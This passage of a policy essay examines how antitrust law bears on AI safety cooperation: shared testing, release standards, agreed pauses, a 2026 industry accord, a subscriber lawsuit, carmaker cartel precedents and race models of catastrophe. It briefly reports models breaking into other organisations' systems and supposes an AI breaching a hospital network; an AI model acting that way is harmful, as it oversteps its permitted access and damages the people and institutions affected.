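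A duty to notify victims raises two difficulties. The first is defining the event that triggers it. Khan points out that the United States still has no settled definition of a reportable "critical" incident four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks, though entering another organisation's computer without permission is at least easier to define than most AI failures. The second, harder difficulty is that if the deadline runs from discovery, companies have an incentive not to look for incidents. The duty would therefore need a monitoring requirement, and perhaps a lighter penalty for companies that find and report their own incidents quickly, as pilots get in aviation.

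None of the arrangements below gives an outsider harmed by a model, like Services Australia, a right to hear about it.

| Body or arrangement | Other members or developers | US government | Customers | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Plant grades and event reports | Event reports | Nothing directly | Very little |
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | Reports without names | The same, plus names in accidents and crimes | Reports without names | Reports without names |
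| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities | Channels planned | Nothing directly | General guidance |
| White House commitments, 2023 | Promised, with public evidence for 9 of 16 companies | Promised, with public evidence for 2 of 16 | Public reports on models | Public reports on models |
| Federal review under the June 2026 order | Early access to some models for trusted partners | Models before release | Nothing announced | Not even the framework, as of August |
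| The Accord | Meetings on standards, but no audit reports | No audit reports required | Roadmaps for controls | Roadmaps for controls |
| OpenAI's disclosure page | Cases OpenAI selects | The same | The same | The same |

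## When a safety agreement between rivals restrains competition

Competition law becomes a problem when companies go beyond sharing safety information and agree on how to act on it. A customer could challenge a joint promise to drop a dangerous training method, even though each company could lawfully drop it alone.

Safety cooperation is joint work that helps each company make its own products safer and leaves each free to decide what to build and when to sell it. In an agreement to limit output, rivals promise each other to sell less than they otherwise would, or to sell later. In an agreement to slow innovation, they promise to do less research, or to do it later, so products improve more slowly.

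One way to tell whether a safety agreement restrains competition is to look at what happens to the company that solves a safety problem first. Suppose three developers discover that their new models can help amateurs make a pathogen, and they need two, six and twelve weeks to fix this. If they have agreed only not to release a model that fails a certain test, each can launch when its own model passes, but if they have agreed to wait for each other, they all launch after twelve weeks. The fastest company then loses ten weeks of sales and much of its commercial reason to fix the problem quickly. But it also has less reason to pretend that the problem is fixed when it isn't, which is a major reason some people want companies to wait for each other.

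### From a shared vulnerability to an agreed pause

Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, lists the main forms that cooperation between AI developers could take. Four of them, in rough order of legal risk, are:

| Agreement | What each company still decides alone | Probable legal risk | What would increase the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing a vulnerability | Whether and how to fix it | Low | Discussing launch dates or prices as well |
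| Joint testing | Whether to release the model | Fairly low | Testing unreleased models, which reveals rivals' plans |
| A common release standard | When to release a model that passes | Moderate | A standard that shuts out a rival for no good safety reason |
| An agreed pause | Very little | High | Binding commitments and penalties |

OpenAI and Anthropic ran a joint evaluation in 2025, but only of models they had already released. Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may have been the reason. If so, the law discouraged the more useful test, which could have found dangers before release. Competition authorities have some reason to worry about tests of unreleased models, because the tester learns what its rival is about to sell. An outside evaluator could avoid much of this by testing both companies' models and telling each company only about safety problems.

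A common standard can do a lot of harm to competition while looking respectable. In 1980, the National Fire Protection Association, whose electrical code many American states and cities write into law, was due to vote on allowing plastic conduit (the tubing that protects wires in buildings). Makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against it, and the proposal failed by 394 to 390. A maker of plastic conduit sued, and in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) the Supreme Court refused to shield the steel companies from liability. The companies had argued that plastic conduit was a fire hazard, and may have believed it, but they had packed the meeting instead of relying on the evidence.

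The AI equivalent would be a release standard that required companies to monitor their models after release, which open-weight developers can't do. A court would want to see the safety evidence for the standard, and would probably ask whether anyone without a competing product had a say in it.

The pause has a more detailed design. Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) describes a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett:

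1. Frontier models undergo tests for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops working on it.
3. Other developers hear about the failure and stop work on similar models.
4. Researchers investigate the capability and look for ways to make it safe.
5. Work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

The legal risk comes mostly from the third step. A court could treat a contract in which all the developers agree to stop as a plain agreement to limit output, whereas there is no agreement to challenge if each developer decides for itself, even under heavy public pressure. In an intermediate version, each developer would sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would run the tests and order the pauses. Felstead thinks this would be easier to defend, but notes that one company's failed test would still keep another company's product off the market.

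American courts have previously treated separate contracts as evidence of an agreement between rivals. In the 1990s, Toys "R" Us persuaded toy makers one at a time to restrict what they sold to discount warehouse clubs, and assured each that its rivals were doing the same. An appeals court upheld the Federal Trade Commission's finding that the toy makers had in effect agreed with each other. An auditor could create the same problem by telling Google that Meta would wait if Google did.

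A pause by rival companies needs firm commitments and some way to catch cheats, because each company would gain by continuing in secret. But a plaintiff would use those commitments and checks to prove that an agreement existed.

### How an American court would judge them

Agreements to limit output are among the few practices that American courts usually condemn automatically. The first dispute in a case about an AI pause would therefore be whether the pause counts as an agreement to limit output. If it did, the companies would lose without getting to explain the danger they were trying to prevent.

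If it did not, the court would apply the rule of reason:

1. The plaintiff has to show that the agreement substantially harms competition, for instance through higher prices or worse products.
2. The companies then have to show that it also benefits competition.
3. The plaintiff can answer that a less restrictive agreement would have produced the same benefit.

If the benefit survives the third step, the court weighs it against the harm.

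The second step is the hard one for a safety agreement, because of *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to discuss fees until a client had chosen one of them. The society argued that price competition would lead engineers to produce cheap and dangerous designs. The Supreme Court called this argument a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition serves the public, so an industry could not defend a restraint by arguing that competition in its field was too dangerous.

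Safety can still count under the ruling. A shared test that lets a hospital compare two models benefits competition by helping the hospital choose. Sharing information about a vulnerability leads to better products. But the companies can't defend an agreement by arguing that the public would be safer if they competed less, which is nearly the whole argument for a pause.

Felstead thinks a court might look more kindly on a monitored pause triggered by test results, because AI's worst risks fall on people who never bought anything. A client who wants a sound building can pay for a good engineer, but the victim of a pathogen had no part in choosing the model that helped to make it. This difference may not persuade a court, since most people who cross a bridge didn't hire the engineer either, and the Court still rejected the engineers' safety argument. The companies can more realistically hope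 that a judge would see catastrophic risk as different in kind, but few general counsels would want to rely on that.

The potential damages help explain their caution. If 10 million subscribers each pay $20 a month, and a court finds that an agreed slowdown made the service 5% less valuable for six months, the damages would be $60 million. The Sherman Act's private remedy triples that to $180 million. Under federal law, a plaintiff can collect the whole amount from any one of the companies, even one that played a small part in the agreement, and that company can't make the others pay a share.

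### Ways to get permission first

Several existing laws and procedures reduce this risk. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller writes that companies have more room for collective safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. That looks right for sharing and testing, but much less so for a pause.

The 1984 joint-research act guarantees that a court will judge a qualifying venture by the rule of reason. Members that notify the government within 90 days of signing owe only actual damages if they lose, so the damages in the example above would be $60 million. Congress extended the act to joint production in 1993 and to standards organisations in 2004. The 2004 extension protects the organisation itself but not the companies that take part in it. If the Accord's signatories founded a standards body, the act would protect the body, but it would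 not protect Google and Meta for what they did there.

The act also expressly leaves out agreements that restrict output. Felstead proposes that Congress let companies limit output in response to particular dangers, such as a newly discovered capability, under a public process with a time limit.

A 2015 cybersecurity law goes further for a narrower activity, exempting companies from antitrust law when they exchange information about cyber threats or defences for cybersecurity purposes. Information about a jailbreak that helps someone write malware might qualify, while a new way to test models for deception probably wouldn't. The law does not protect exchanges about prices or future competitive plans, which would include launch dates. A stopgap keeps its protections in force until 11 December 2026. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*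 (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that banks, utilities and others want Congress to extend them through 2035.

Companies can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to sue. In July 2020 it cleared a plan by Eli Lilly and five other drug makers to share information about manufacturing capacity for COVID-19 antibody treatments, provided they did not discuss prices. Such a letter would suit joint testing well, but it would not stop a customer or a state from suing, and the department can change its mind about future conduct.

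The Justice Department and the FTC offer less general guidance than they used to. In December 2024 they withdrew their guidelines on collaboration among competitors, which had described some arrangements they were unlikely to challenge. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the FTC's chairman, voted against the withdrawal. According to Felstead, the two agencies had opened a public inquiry into new guidelines by June 2026, and several submissions asked for protection for AI safety work.

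The Defense Production Act of 1950 offers stronger protection. It lets the president or a delegate set up a voluntary agreement among companies if there may be a direct threat to national defence. A company that follows the agreement has a defence against antitrust claims. The government sponsors the agreement and supervises meetings, and the attorney general must find that no less anticompetitive agreement could reasonably achieve the same purpose. The agreement expires after five years unless the government renews it. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 so that companies could coordinate supplies of masks, drugs and other medical goods.

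Most such agreements help companies produce or deliver more of something. An administration that wanted an AI slowdown could try to use one for that purpose by arguing that an uncontrolled model threatens national defence. Joint work on securing models against theft would fit the act more easily.

*Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that companies could turn to a state government for protection from federal antitrust law. Since 1943, the Supreme Court has held that this law does not forbid restraints that a state imposes as a matter of policy. Private companies share that protection only if the state sets out its policy clearly and actively supervises what they do, which would take more than signing a permit. California might be able to supervise AI developers properly, but a state without technical staff would struggle. Even with proper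 supervision, the companies would remain exposed to other states' antitrust laws.

### Carmakers that agreed not to compete on pollution

Governments have twice used competition rules against carmakers that allegedly cooperated to delay or limit improvements in pollution control. These rules can therefore support safety, even though they can look like an obstacle to it.

American carmakers set up a joint programme on air pollution in 1953, as smog in Los Angeles worsened. Two years later they agreed to share patents on pollution-control devices royalty-free, so each company could use whatever the others invented. In January 1969, the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, alleging that the programme's real effect was to ensure that no company would introduce pollution controls before the others.

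According to the government's complaint, the carmakers agreed in 1961 to wait until the 1963 model year to install a device that recycled fumes from the engine's crankcase on cars outside California, although they could have done it a year earlier and at least some of them were willing to. The government also accused them of agreeing in 1964 to tell California that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models.

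California law made exhaust controls compulsory soon after state officials had approved at least two devices. In June 1964 they approved four, all from companies outside the car industry. The carmakers then concluded that they could fit their own devices to the 1966 models after all.

The carmakers settled in 1969 without admitting wrongdoing, so no court ruled on the evidence. The settlement barred them from agreeing to delay pollution controls and required them to license the shared patents without royalties. Pollution rules tightened sharply soon afterwards, which makes it hard to tell how much the settlement changed.

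The European case is better established, because the companies admitted taking part. Diesel cars can remove nitrogen oxides from their exhaust by injecting a liquid called AdBlue, and a car with a larger tank can use more of it between refills. The European Commission found that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, including Audi and Porsche, discussed the technology at regular technical meetings from 2009 to 2014. They agreed on tank sizes and how far a car should travel between refills, and shared estimates of how much AdBlue their cars would use. Each company therefore knew that the others would not clean their exhaust much better than the law required.

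In July 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen €502 million and BMW €373 million. Daimler escaped a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission only had to show that the companies could have competed to make cleaner cars and had agreed not to. It did not need to show that anyone had fixed prices or broken an emissions limit.

The Commission also told the carmakers which joint work was acceptable. They could standardise the filler neck for the AdBlue tank, discuss quality standards for the liquid and develop a shared software platform for dosing it, none of which limited how clean any company could make its cars.

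Both cases are more comparable to the Accord's meetings on safety standards than to an AI pause. The carmakers held back safety equipment and went on selling the cars, whereas a pause would hold back the dangerous product itself. If six companies compare how much monitoring each does, they could easily settle on an amount that all of them find comfortable, and then none would gain customers by doing more. A standard avoids most of this danger if it sets only a minimum and leaves each company free to exceed it and advertise doing so.

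The dates from the December meeting pass that test. Each signatory has to hire an auditor by 31 December, but could have hired one in October to embarrass the others. The carmakers, by contrast, allegedly agreed on the earliest date at which any of them would act.

### Whether research ventures help firms collude

The carmaker cases show that joint technical work can hide collusion. Economists have tried to find out how often it does by studying the ventures that companies registered under the 1984 act.

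*Collusion through Joint R&D* (Duso, Röller and Seldeslachts, 2014) used market shares to look for collusion in joint ventures. If a joint venture lowers its members' costs, they should sell more and take customers from outsiders. If members use it to collude, they cut sales to raise prices, and outsiders make up part of the lost sales.

| | Members' output | Outsiders' output | Members' share |
|---|---|---|---|
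| Before the venture | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| After, if costs fall | 70 | 38 | 65% |
| After, if members collude | 50 | 45 | 53% |

These invented numbers illustrate why a falling share points to collusion in this model. A rising share doesn't rule it out, because large cost savings from the venture could hide some collusion.

The three economists then estimated how joining ventures affected companies' market shares, correcting for companies' choices about which ventures to join and how much to spend on research. Ventures seemed to make companies more efficient when the members did not compete with each other. But when a large network of ventures with overlapping membership linked direct competitors, their market shares fell, as the model predicts for collusion.

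Goeree and Helland studied the question using a 1993 policy change, when the Justice Department began giving automatic immunity to the first cartel member to confess before an investigation started. This made collusion much riskier, because any partner might turn the others in, but it did not make joint research less useful. If companies joined ventures only for the research, the new policy should not have affected how many joined.

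The policy apparently made firms less likely to join research joint ventures. In *Do Research Joint Ventures Serve a Collusive Function?*, Goeree and Helland used data on ventures formed between 1986 and 2001, adjusting for the features of each venture and firm. They estimated that the policy lowered the probability of joining by an average of 34% for telecommunications firms, 33% for computer and semiconductor manufacturers, and 27% for oil refiners. Goeree, now publishing as Michelle Sovinsky, reached the same broad conclusion in a later version of the study (2022).

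The fall doesn't mean that a third of the ventures were cartels. An honest company might also have stayed out if its lawyers worried that a partner would misreport an innocent conversation. Telecommunications also changed enormously in the 1990s for unrelated reasons. But Congress extended the joint-research act in the same year, which should have made ventures more attractive, so unrelated changes don't easily explain the fall.

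Neither study looked at safety work or observed collusion directly. Together they give fairly good evidence that some companies use joint research as cover for collusion, and that the risk is greatest when direct competitors meet in several settings. AI developers are moving in that direction. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all belong to both the Accord and the Frontier Model Forum, and they sell similar products to the same customers.

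The market-share test would be hard to apply to the Accord, because AI companies' market shares change quickly for many reasons. A competition authority could instead check whether the signatories' launch dates started to bunch together, or whether their prices stopped falling while outsiders' prices kept falling.

### The request for a waiver

AI companies had been asking for legal clarity well before the Accord. Felstead's longer paper, *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), quotes Anthropic asking regulators what safety coordination existing law permits. Senators then went further and at one stage secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill, according to Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026).

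The argument became public on 12 September 2026, when Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for companies to slow the rate at which they make models more capable. Amodei (2026) proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, governments would then seek a wider agreement with authoritarian countries. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination in the second step were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

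Amodei asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to the Associated Press report *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). This wording is narrower than the plan it was meant to support, because companies could use such a waiver to discuss how fast they were moving, but a promise to slow down goes beyond conversation. Amodei also stressed that pacing did not mean halting. Pacing would give up much less progress than halting, but an agreement to launch in March instead of January still restrains competition.

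Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly responded favourably the same day. Altman wrote that "we do not believe we need to wait for an antitrust exemption" to begin giving the public more confidence in AI safety. His position was well supported if he meant sharing and testing.

Three days later, Ferguson told an audience at Georgetown University that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" when companies ask for regulations and an antitrust exemption together. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, notes that Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. He reasoned that regulations would keep new competitors out while the exemption let the existing ones stop competing with each other. Either one alone would be less harmful, since a cartel with no barriers to entry attracts newcomers who undercut it. His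 position is consistent with his vote to keep the old guidelines, because guidance explains what the law allows, while an exemption changes the law.

Other officials also objected. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said at a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption for such powerful companies. The administration later dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to the legal news service Law360 in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360 describes the request as a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, which is much broader than Amodei's narrow waiver. The dispute is partly about which of these the companies would get.

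On 18 September, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google in federal court in northern California. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. According to Huamani, they allege that the public exchange of 12 September was an illegal agreement to slow AI development, and that slower development would give subscribers less for their money. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several companies wrote of the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption.

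The case is less than three months old and has not gone to trial. To reach trial, the plaintiffs must allege facts that plausibly suggest an actual agreement, because the Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough. Praising an essay, as the executives did, is not obviously a promise to act. The plaintiffs will also have trouble proving damages unless they can show that the companies slowed down because of the alleged agreement. When Anthropic delayed its next model in November, its chief executive called the company's steps voluntary and unilateral.

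Public statements can still be legally risky. In 2010, the FTC settled a case against the truck-rental company U-Haul, whose chairman had used a call with investors to signal that U-Haul would keep its prices up if its rival Budget followed. Budget had not agreed to anything, but the FTC treated the invitation itself as an offence under its separate power to act against "unfair methods of competition". An open appeal for the government's permission is much easier to defend than a hint about prices, but a chief executive who publicly offered to delay a model if three named rivals did the same would be taking a risk.

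Supporters of clearer antitrust protection mainly argue that legal uncertainty deters companies from doing things a court would probably allow. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, favour a bill to address this for work on AI security risks. Deterrence is plausible, but the evidence for it comes largely from the companies, which would benefit from more protection. Even without an exemption, they have signed a Forum agreement to share information about vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities. That suggests the law has not deterred them from the easier kinds of sharing, though it may have made them share less.

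Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a "ruse" and propose another way to structure safety talks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can make AI more dangerous, but asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. He adds that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. A slowdown that froze everyone's position would benefit the leader, although the leader would also give up the most sales during the slowdown.

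Competition experts mostly took a position between the two sides. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce put the question to a panel with a wide range of political views. Most opposed a formal exemption but saw value in agency guidance, including review letters. One warned of a long history of industries that set anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another preferred guidance because agencies can amend or withdraw it more easily than Congress can repeal a law. Only one or so would consider an exemption. The Chamber quoted the panelists anonymously and did not publish a count, so their answers are only a sample of informed opinion.

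The panel's answer works well for three of the four agreements in the table above. With guidance, companies could learn how to share vulnerabilities, test each other's models and write a release standard without violating antitrust law. Guidance would do little to protect a binding pause, because private plaintiffs and courts don't have to follow it. Preparing for a possible pause therefore requires a statute.

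That statute could permit the companies to agree on a pause, or it could require one. A requirement has large advantages because it covers companies that would never have joined and leaves the decision with people who don't sell the product. Felstead also points out that companies obeying a legal duty are not conspiring. The main disadvantage is that officials would have to recognise the danger, which developers usually see first. A law could combine the two approaches by letting companies propose a pause that takes effect only if the government approves it for a fixed period.

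*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation that would include mandatory testing, embedded evaluators, and speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves. Companies can lobby together for such a law without violating antitrust law, even if they expect to profit from it, because the Supreme Court has protected joint appeals to the government since 1961.

### What the president's signature protects

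Government endorsement gives a company no antitrust immunity. The clearest authority is *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940). In the 1930s, large American oil companies bought surplus petrol from small refiners to keep it from pushing prices down. When the government prosecuted them, they replied that federal officials had known about and encouraged the purchases. The Supreme Court held that this made no difference, even if officials had "winked at them or tacitly approved them". Congress had created a formal procedure for approving such arrangements at the time, and the companies had not used it.

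The Accord's signatories are in a similar position. The Defense Production Act gives the president a formal way to protect an agreement among competitors, but the Accord does not use it, and his signature on a voluntary pact does not provide the same protection.

In practice, the endorsement makes a federal case less likely. The signatories could also cite the ceremony as evidence that they had nothing to hide, which might influence a judge weighing their purpose. But a private plaintiff generally has four years to sue for damages. If the signatories made an unlawful agreement at one of their meetings in early 2027, customers could still sue over it in early 2031, two years after Trump's term ends. The European Commission could also investigate, since the companies sell their models in Europe and no American official can waive European law.

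Most of the Accord should not need protection, because each company's promises concern its own conduct. The meetings on common standards are riskier, but the signatories could reduce the risk by publishing the standards and not discussing launch dates. Trade associations routinely have a competition lawyer attend their meetings for the same reason.

The agreement signed at the White House contains no promise to slow down. If the signatories later decided together to delay their next models, that would be a new agreement, and the White House agreement would not protect it.

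## How a consortium changes the pressure to race

The Accord could affect how fast its signatories move, even without a promise to slow down. A company that trusts its rivals to test their models properly has less to lose by testing its own.

Racing pressure is the incentive to cut safety work because a rival may get ahead. Ordinary competition is broader and sometimes rewards safety. Suppose four more weeks of testing would cost a developer $40 million in delayed sales, but hospitals would pay $60 million more for the better-tested model, so the testing is worth doing. Now suppose a rival may launch during those four weeks and take customers worth $100 million. The developer skips the tests to avoid that loss, which is the source of the racing pressure.

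Amodei calls the good kind of competition a "race to the top". In his November essay, he explains that when recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few such conversations, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He has an obvious interest in believing this, and the method can only work for practices that recruits can see, such as publishing risk reports. They can't find out whether a manager cut a test short. Amodei also accepts that the race to the top works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

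### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of racing pressure in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

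A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds. The number e measures the teams' "enmity". If e is 0, they don't care which team wins, and if it is 1, they mind a rival's success as much as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. With n teams, each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, two things change:

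- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the cut gains it εse/µ.
- Its chance of causing a disaster if it wins rises by ε. It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, so this costs it ε/n.

Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the cost, which gives

s = µ/(en), or 1 if µ/(en) is more than 1

More teams make the race more dangerous because each is less likely to win, and so has less to lose by being reckless.

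If all the teams know each other's capabilities, the most capable team wins, but the runner-up limits how careful the leader can be. Suppose the leader has a capability lead of Δ and chooses safety level s, its probability of avoiding disaster. To overtake it, the runner-up must drop its own safety just below s − Δ. That is worth doing if s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), the runner-up's payoff from letting the leader win, where e is the enmity between the teams. The leader therefore can't raise s above Δ/e without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake it. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader accepts a 70% chance of disaster.

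The table uses the formulas in Armstrong and colleagues to calculate the chance of disaster when µ = 2 and e = 1.

| Number of teams | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 6 | 67% | 71% | 72% |

Knowing rivals' capability is dangerous here because teams that are nearly level find out that they are. But when capability matters little and enmity is low, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own. Adding teams can also lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot, because the winner is more likely to be a strong team that didn't need to cut corners.

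A consortium could reduce the risk by merging teams or by giving them a stake in each other's success. Halving enmity in the bottom right cell lowers the risk from 72% to 50%. A consortium could also set a minimum safety level. If every team had to choose a level of at least 0.8, the risk could not exceed 20%, however intensely they competed. The Accord comes closest to setting a minimum, but each company chooses its own minimum.

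The percentages only illustrate which way the risk moves. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model treats a disaster as equally bad for every firm. That assumption fits a catastrophe, but if one company's AI system breaks into a hospital's network, that company will probably suffer more than its rivals, so it has more reason to be careful than the model assumes.

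### When rivals can respond

Teams in this model choose their safety level once, so no team can slow down and wait to see whether the others follow. Recent models that let teams do this give conflicting results.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that when companies lose a lot by coming second and a catastrophe would hurt them all, they race no matter how large the catastrophe would be. A company that expects its rival to keep racing expects to suffer the catastrophe whether or not it stops, so a larger one gives it no extra reason to stop.

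That logic fails if the rival would stop too. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can each stop developing for good. If another month of work would raise a firm's future profits by 2% but carry a 3% chance of destroying the industry, the firm would rather stop, provided its rival does the same. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by this point. If they find out too slowly, both may keep developing until the industry is destroyed.

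The outcome also depends on how much the firms trust each other. If each firm thinks its rival is probably the kind that never stops, both race to disaster. With moderate trust, they could either stop immediately or race forever. Faster detection can even do harm in this case, because each firm is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models firms that can slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and the risk of disaster begins when the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety. Suppose racing would raise both firms' profits by 20% a year, and safety advances at half the speed of the race. If the firms keep pace with safety, their profits grow by 10% a year instead. Slowing down is better for them only if racing carries an effective disaster risk of at least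 10% a year.

In the model, companies that cared only about profit would accept an alarming amount of risk before they wanted to slow down. Concern for the public, which the model leaves out, would make them slow down sooner. Even at levels of risk where pacing is possible, firms may still race, depending on what each expects the other to do. Pacing also becomes harder if firms can hide their most capable models for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts.

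This partly resolves the disagreement with Armstrong and colleagues over whether transparency helps. A company may cut corners if it knows a rival is close behind, but it can slow down more safely if it sees that the rival has slowed down too. A consortium that wants to ease the race should therefore tell members more about each other's conduct than their progress, though the two are hard to separate in practice.

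### Whether the Accord eases the race

The claim that a consortium eases racing pressure rests on three premises:

1. Members believe each other's promises.
2. Outsiders cannot overtake them while they are being careful.
3. The government does not itself demand speed.

The Accord gives signatories little reason to trust each other. It creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), and no company has to show its audits to the other five. On the day of the signing, OpenAI launched products meant to make AI more persistent and independent. Basu also cites a New York Times report from that day that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed safety warnings from their own staff months before the company's models started breaking into other organisations' systems. That report would give rivals reason to doubt OpenAI's commitments. However,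 Altman said OpenAI would postpone its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", which is more persuasive than a signature because a delay could cost the company money.

Outside evaluators with employee-like access, which Amodei proposed in September, could help most, and Anthropic has begun working with some. They could see unreleased models, where the cheater Fudenberg and Koh describe would hide its lead. If all six companies had evaluators who could tell the other signatories whether each company was keeping its promises, those promises would be much easier to believe. But the companies would first need to make each other a promise about speed, and it is doubtful that they could do so lawfully.

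The Accord doesn't bind Chinese companies or most developers of open-weight models. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage of Amodei's essay in which he writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If the signatories worked at half speed for a year while Chinese developers kept their usual pace, that lead would shrink to between zero and 6 months.

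Leaders that slow down might lose less of their lead than expected, because followers who learn from their published work and models would have less to copy. But open-weight developers can also build on each other's models, so a slowdown by the leaders wouldn't necessarily stop them.

Researchers disagree about how much a shrinking lead matters. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a shrinking lead is dangerous because a leader can only be as careful as its lead allows. In Fudenberg and Koh's September model, a leader can stop and let its rival catch up, after which both may move at a safe pace. That would require the Chinese company to prefer a safe pace too, and the Accord provides no way to find out whether it does.

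Amodei rejects a pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same short American lead. Lifland thinks that making superintelligent AI safe would take many years of slowdown, far more than the lead could cover, so the United States should pause as soon as possible and try to negotiate with China. Which approach is better depends on how long the safety work will take. If it takes a few months, American companies might be able to slow down alone, but if it takes a decade, no domestic consortium can provide enough time.

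The Trump administration wants AI developed quickly. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 made "global AI dominance" the goal and described AI as a race for America to win. Basu reports that Trump increasingly treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy, and that he promised not to "stifle" the technology on the morning of the signing. A company whose chief executive has just signed a pact beside the president may find it awkward to announce that it is slowing down.

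Dominance in AI doesn't require every company to move as fast as possible. A government that wants to stay ahead also wants to protect model weights from theft, which takes time. The White House has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but it deals with them after they happen and doesn't limit how fast either country moves.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race too. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most of what people can.) Many supporters of racing see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does. The paper disputes this, arguing that these supporters overestimate the benefits of winning and neglect the risks, including the other side's response. If the paper is right, a pact that presents six companies as America's team could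 increase the pressure on them from abroad.

None of the premises holds well at present. In the near term, the Accord could at most reduce the competitive disadvantage of hiring auditors and fixing controls, because all six signatories have promised to do both. That would be useful, but it would not slow the race.

### Three carmakers and Toyota

On 29 September 1993, President Bill Clinton announced the Partnership for a New Generation of Vehicles with General Motors, Ford and Chrysler. The partnership aimed to produce a prototype family car by 2004 that would travel about 80 miles on a gallon of fuel, three times as far as a typical car of its size, without costing more to own. Federal agencies spent roughly $250 million a year on related research. Foreign carmakers, including Toyota, were not members.

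The three companies shared early research but each built its own car. In 2000 they showed prototypes that combined diesel engines with electric motors and reached between 72 and 80 miles per gallon. None went on sale. The technology added thousands of dollars to the price, and new pollution limits were hard to meet with diesel engines. In January 2002, the Bush administration replaced the partnership with a programme on hydrogen fuel cells.

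Toyota, which was left out of the partnership, began selling the Prius, a petrol-electric hybrid, in Japan in December 1997, before the members had shown their prototypes. The Prius was less ambitious than those prototypes, with an official rating of about 48 miles per gallon when it reached the United States in 2000.

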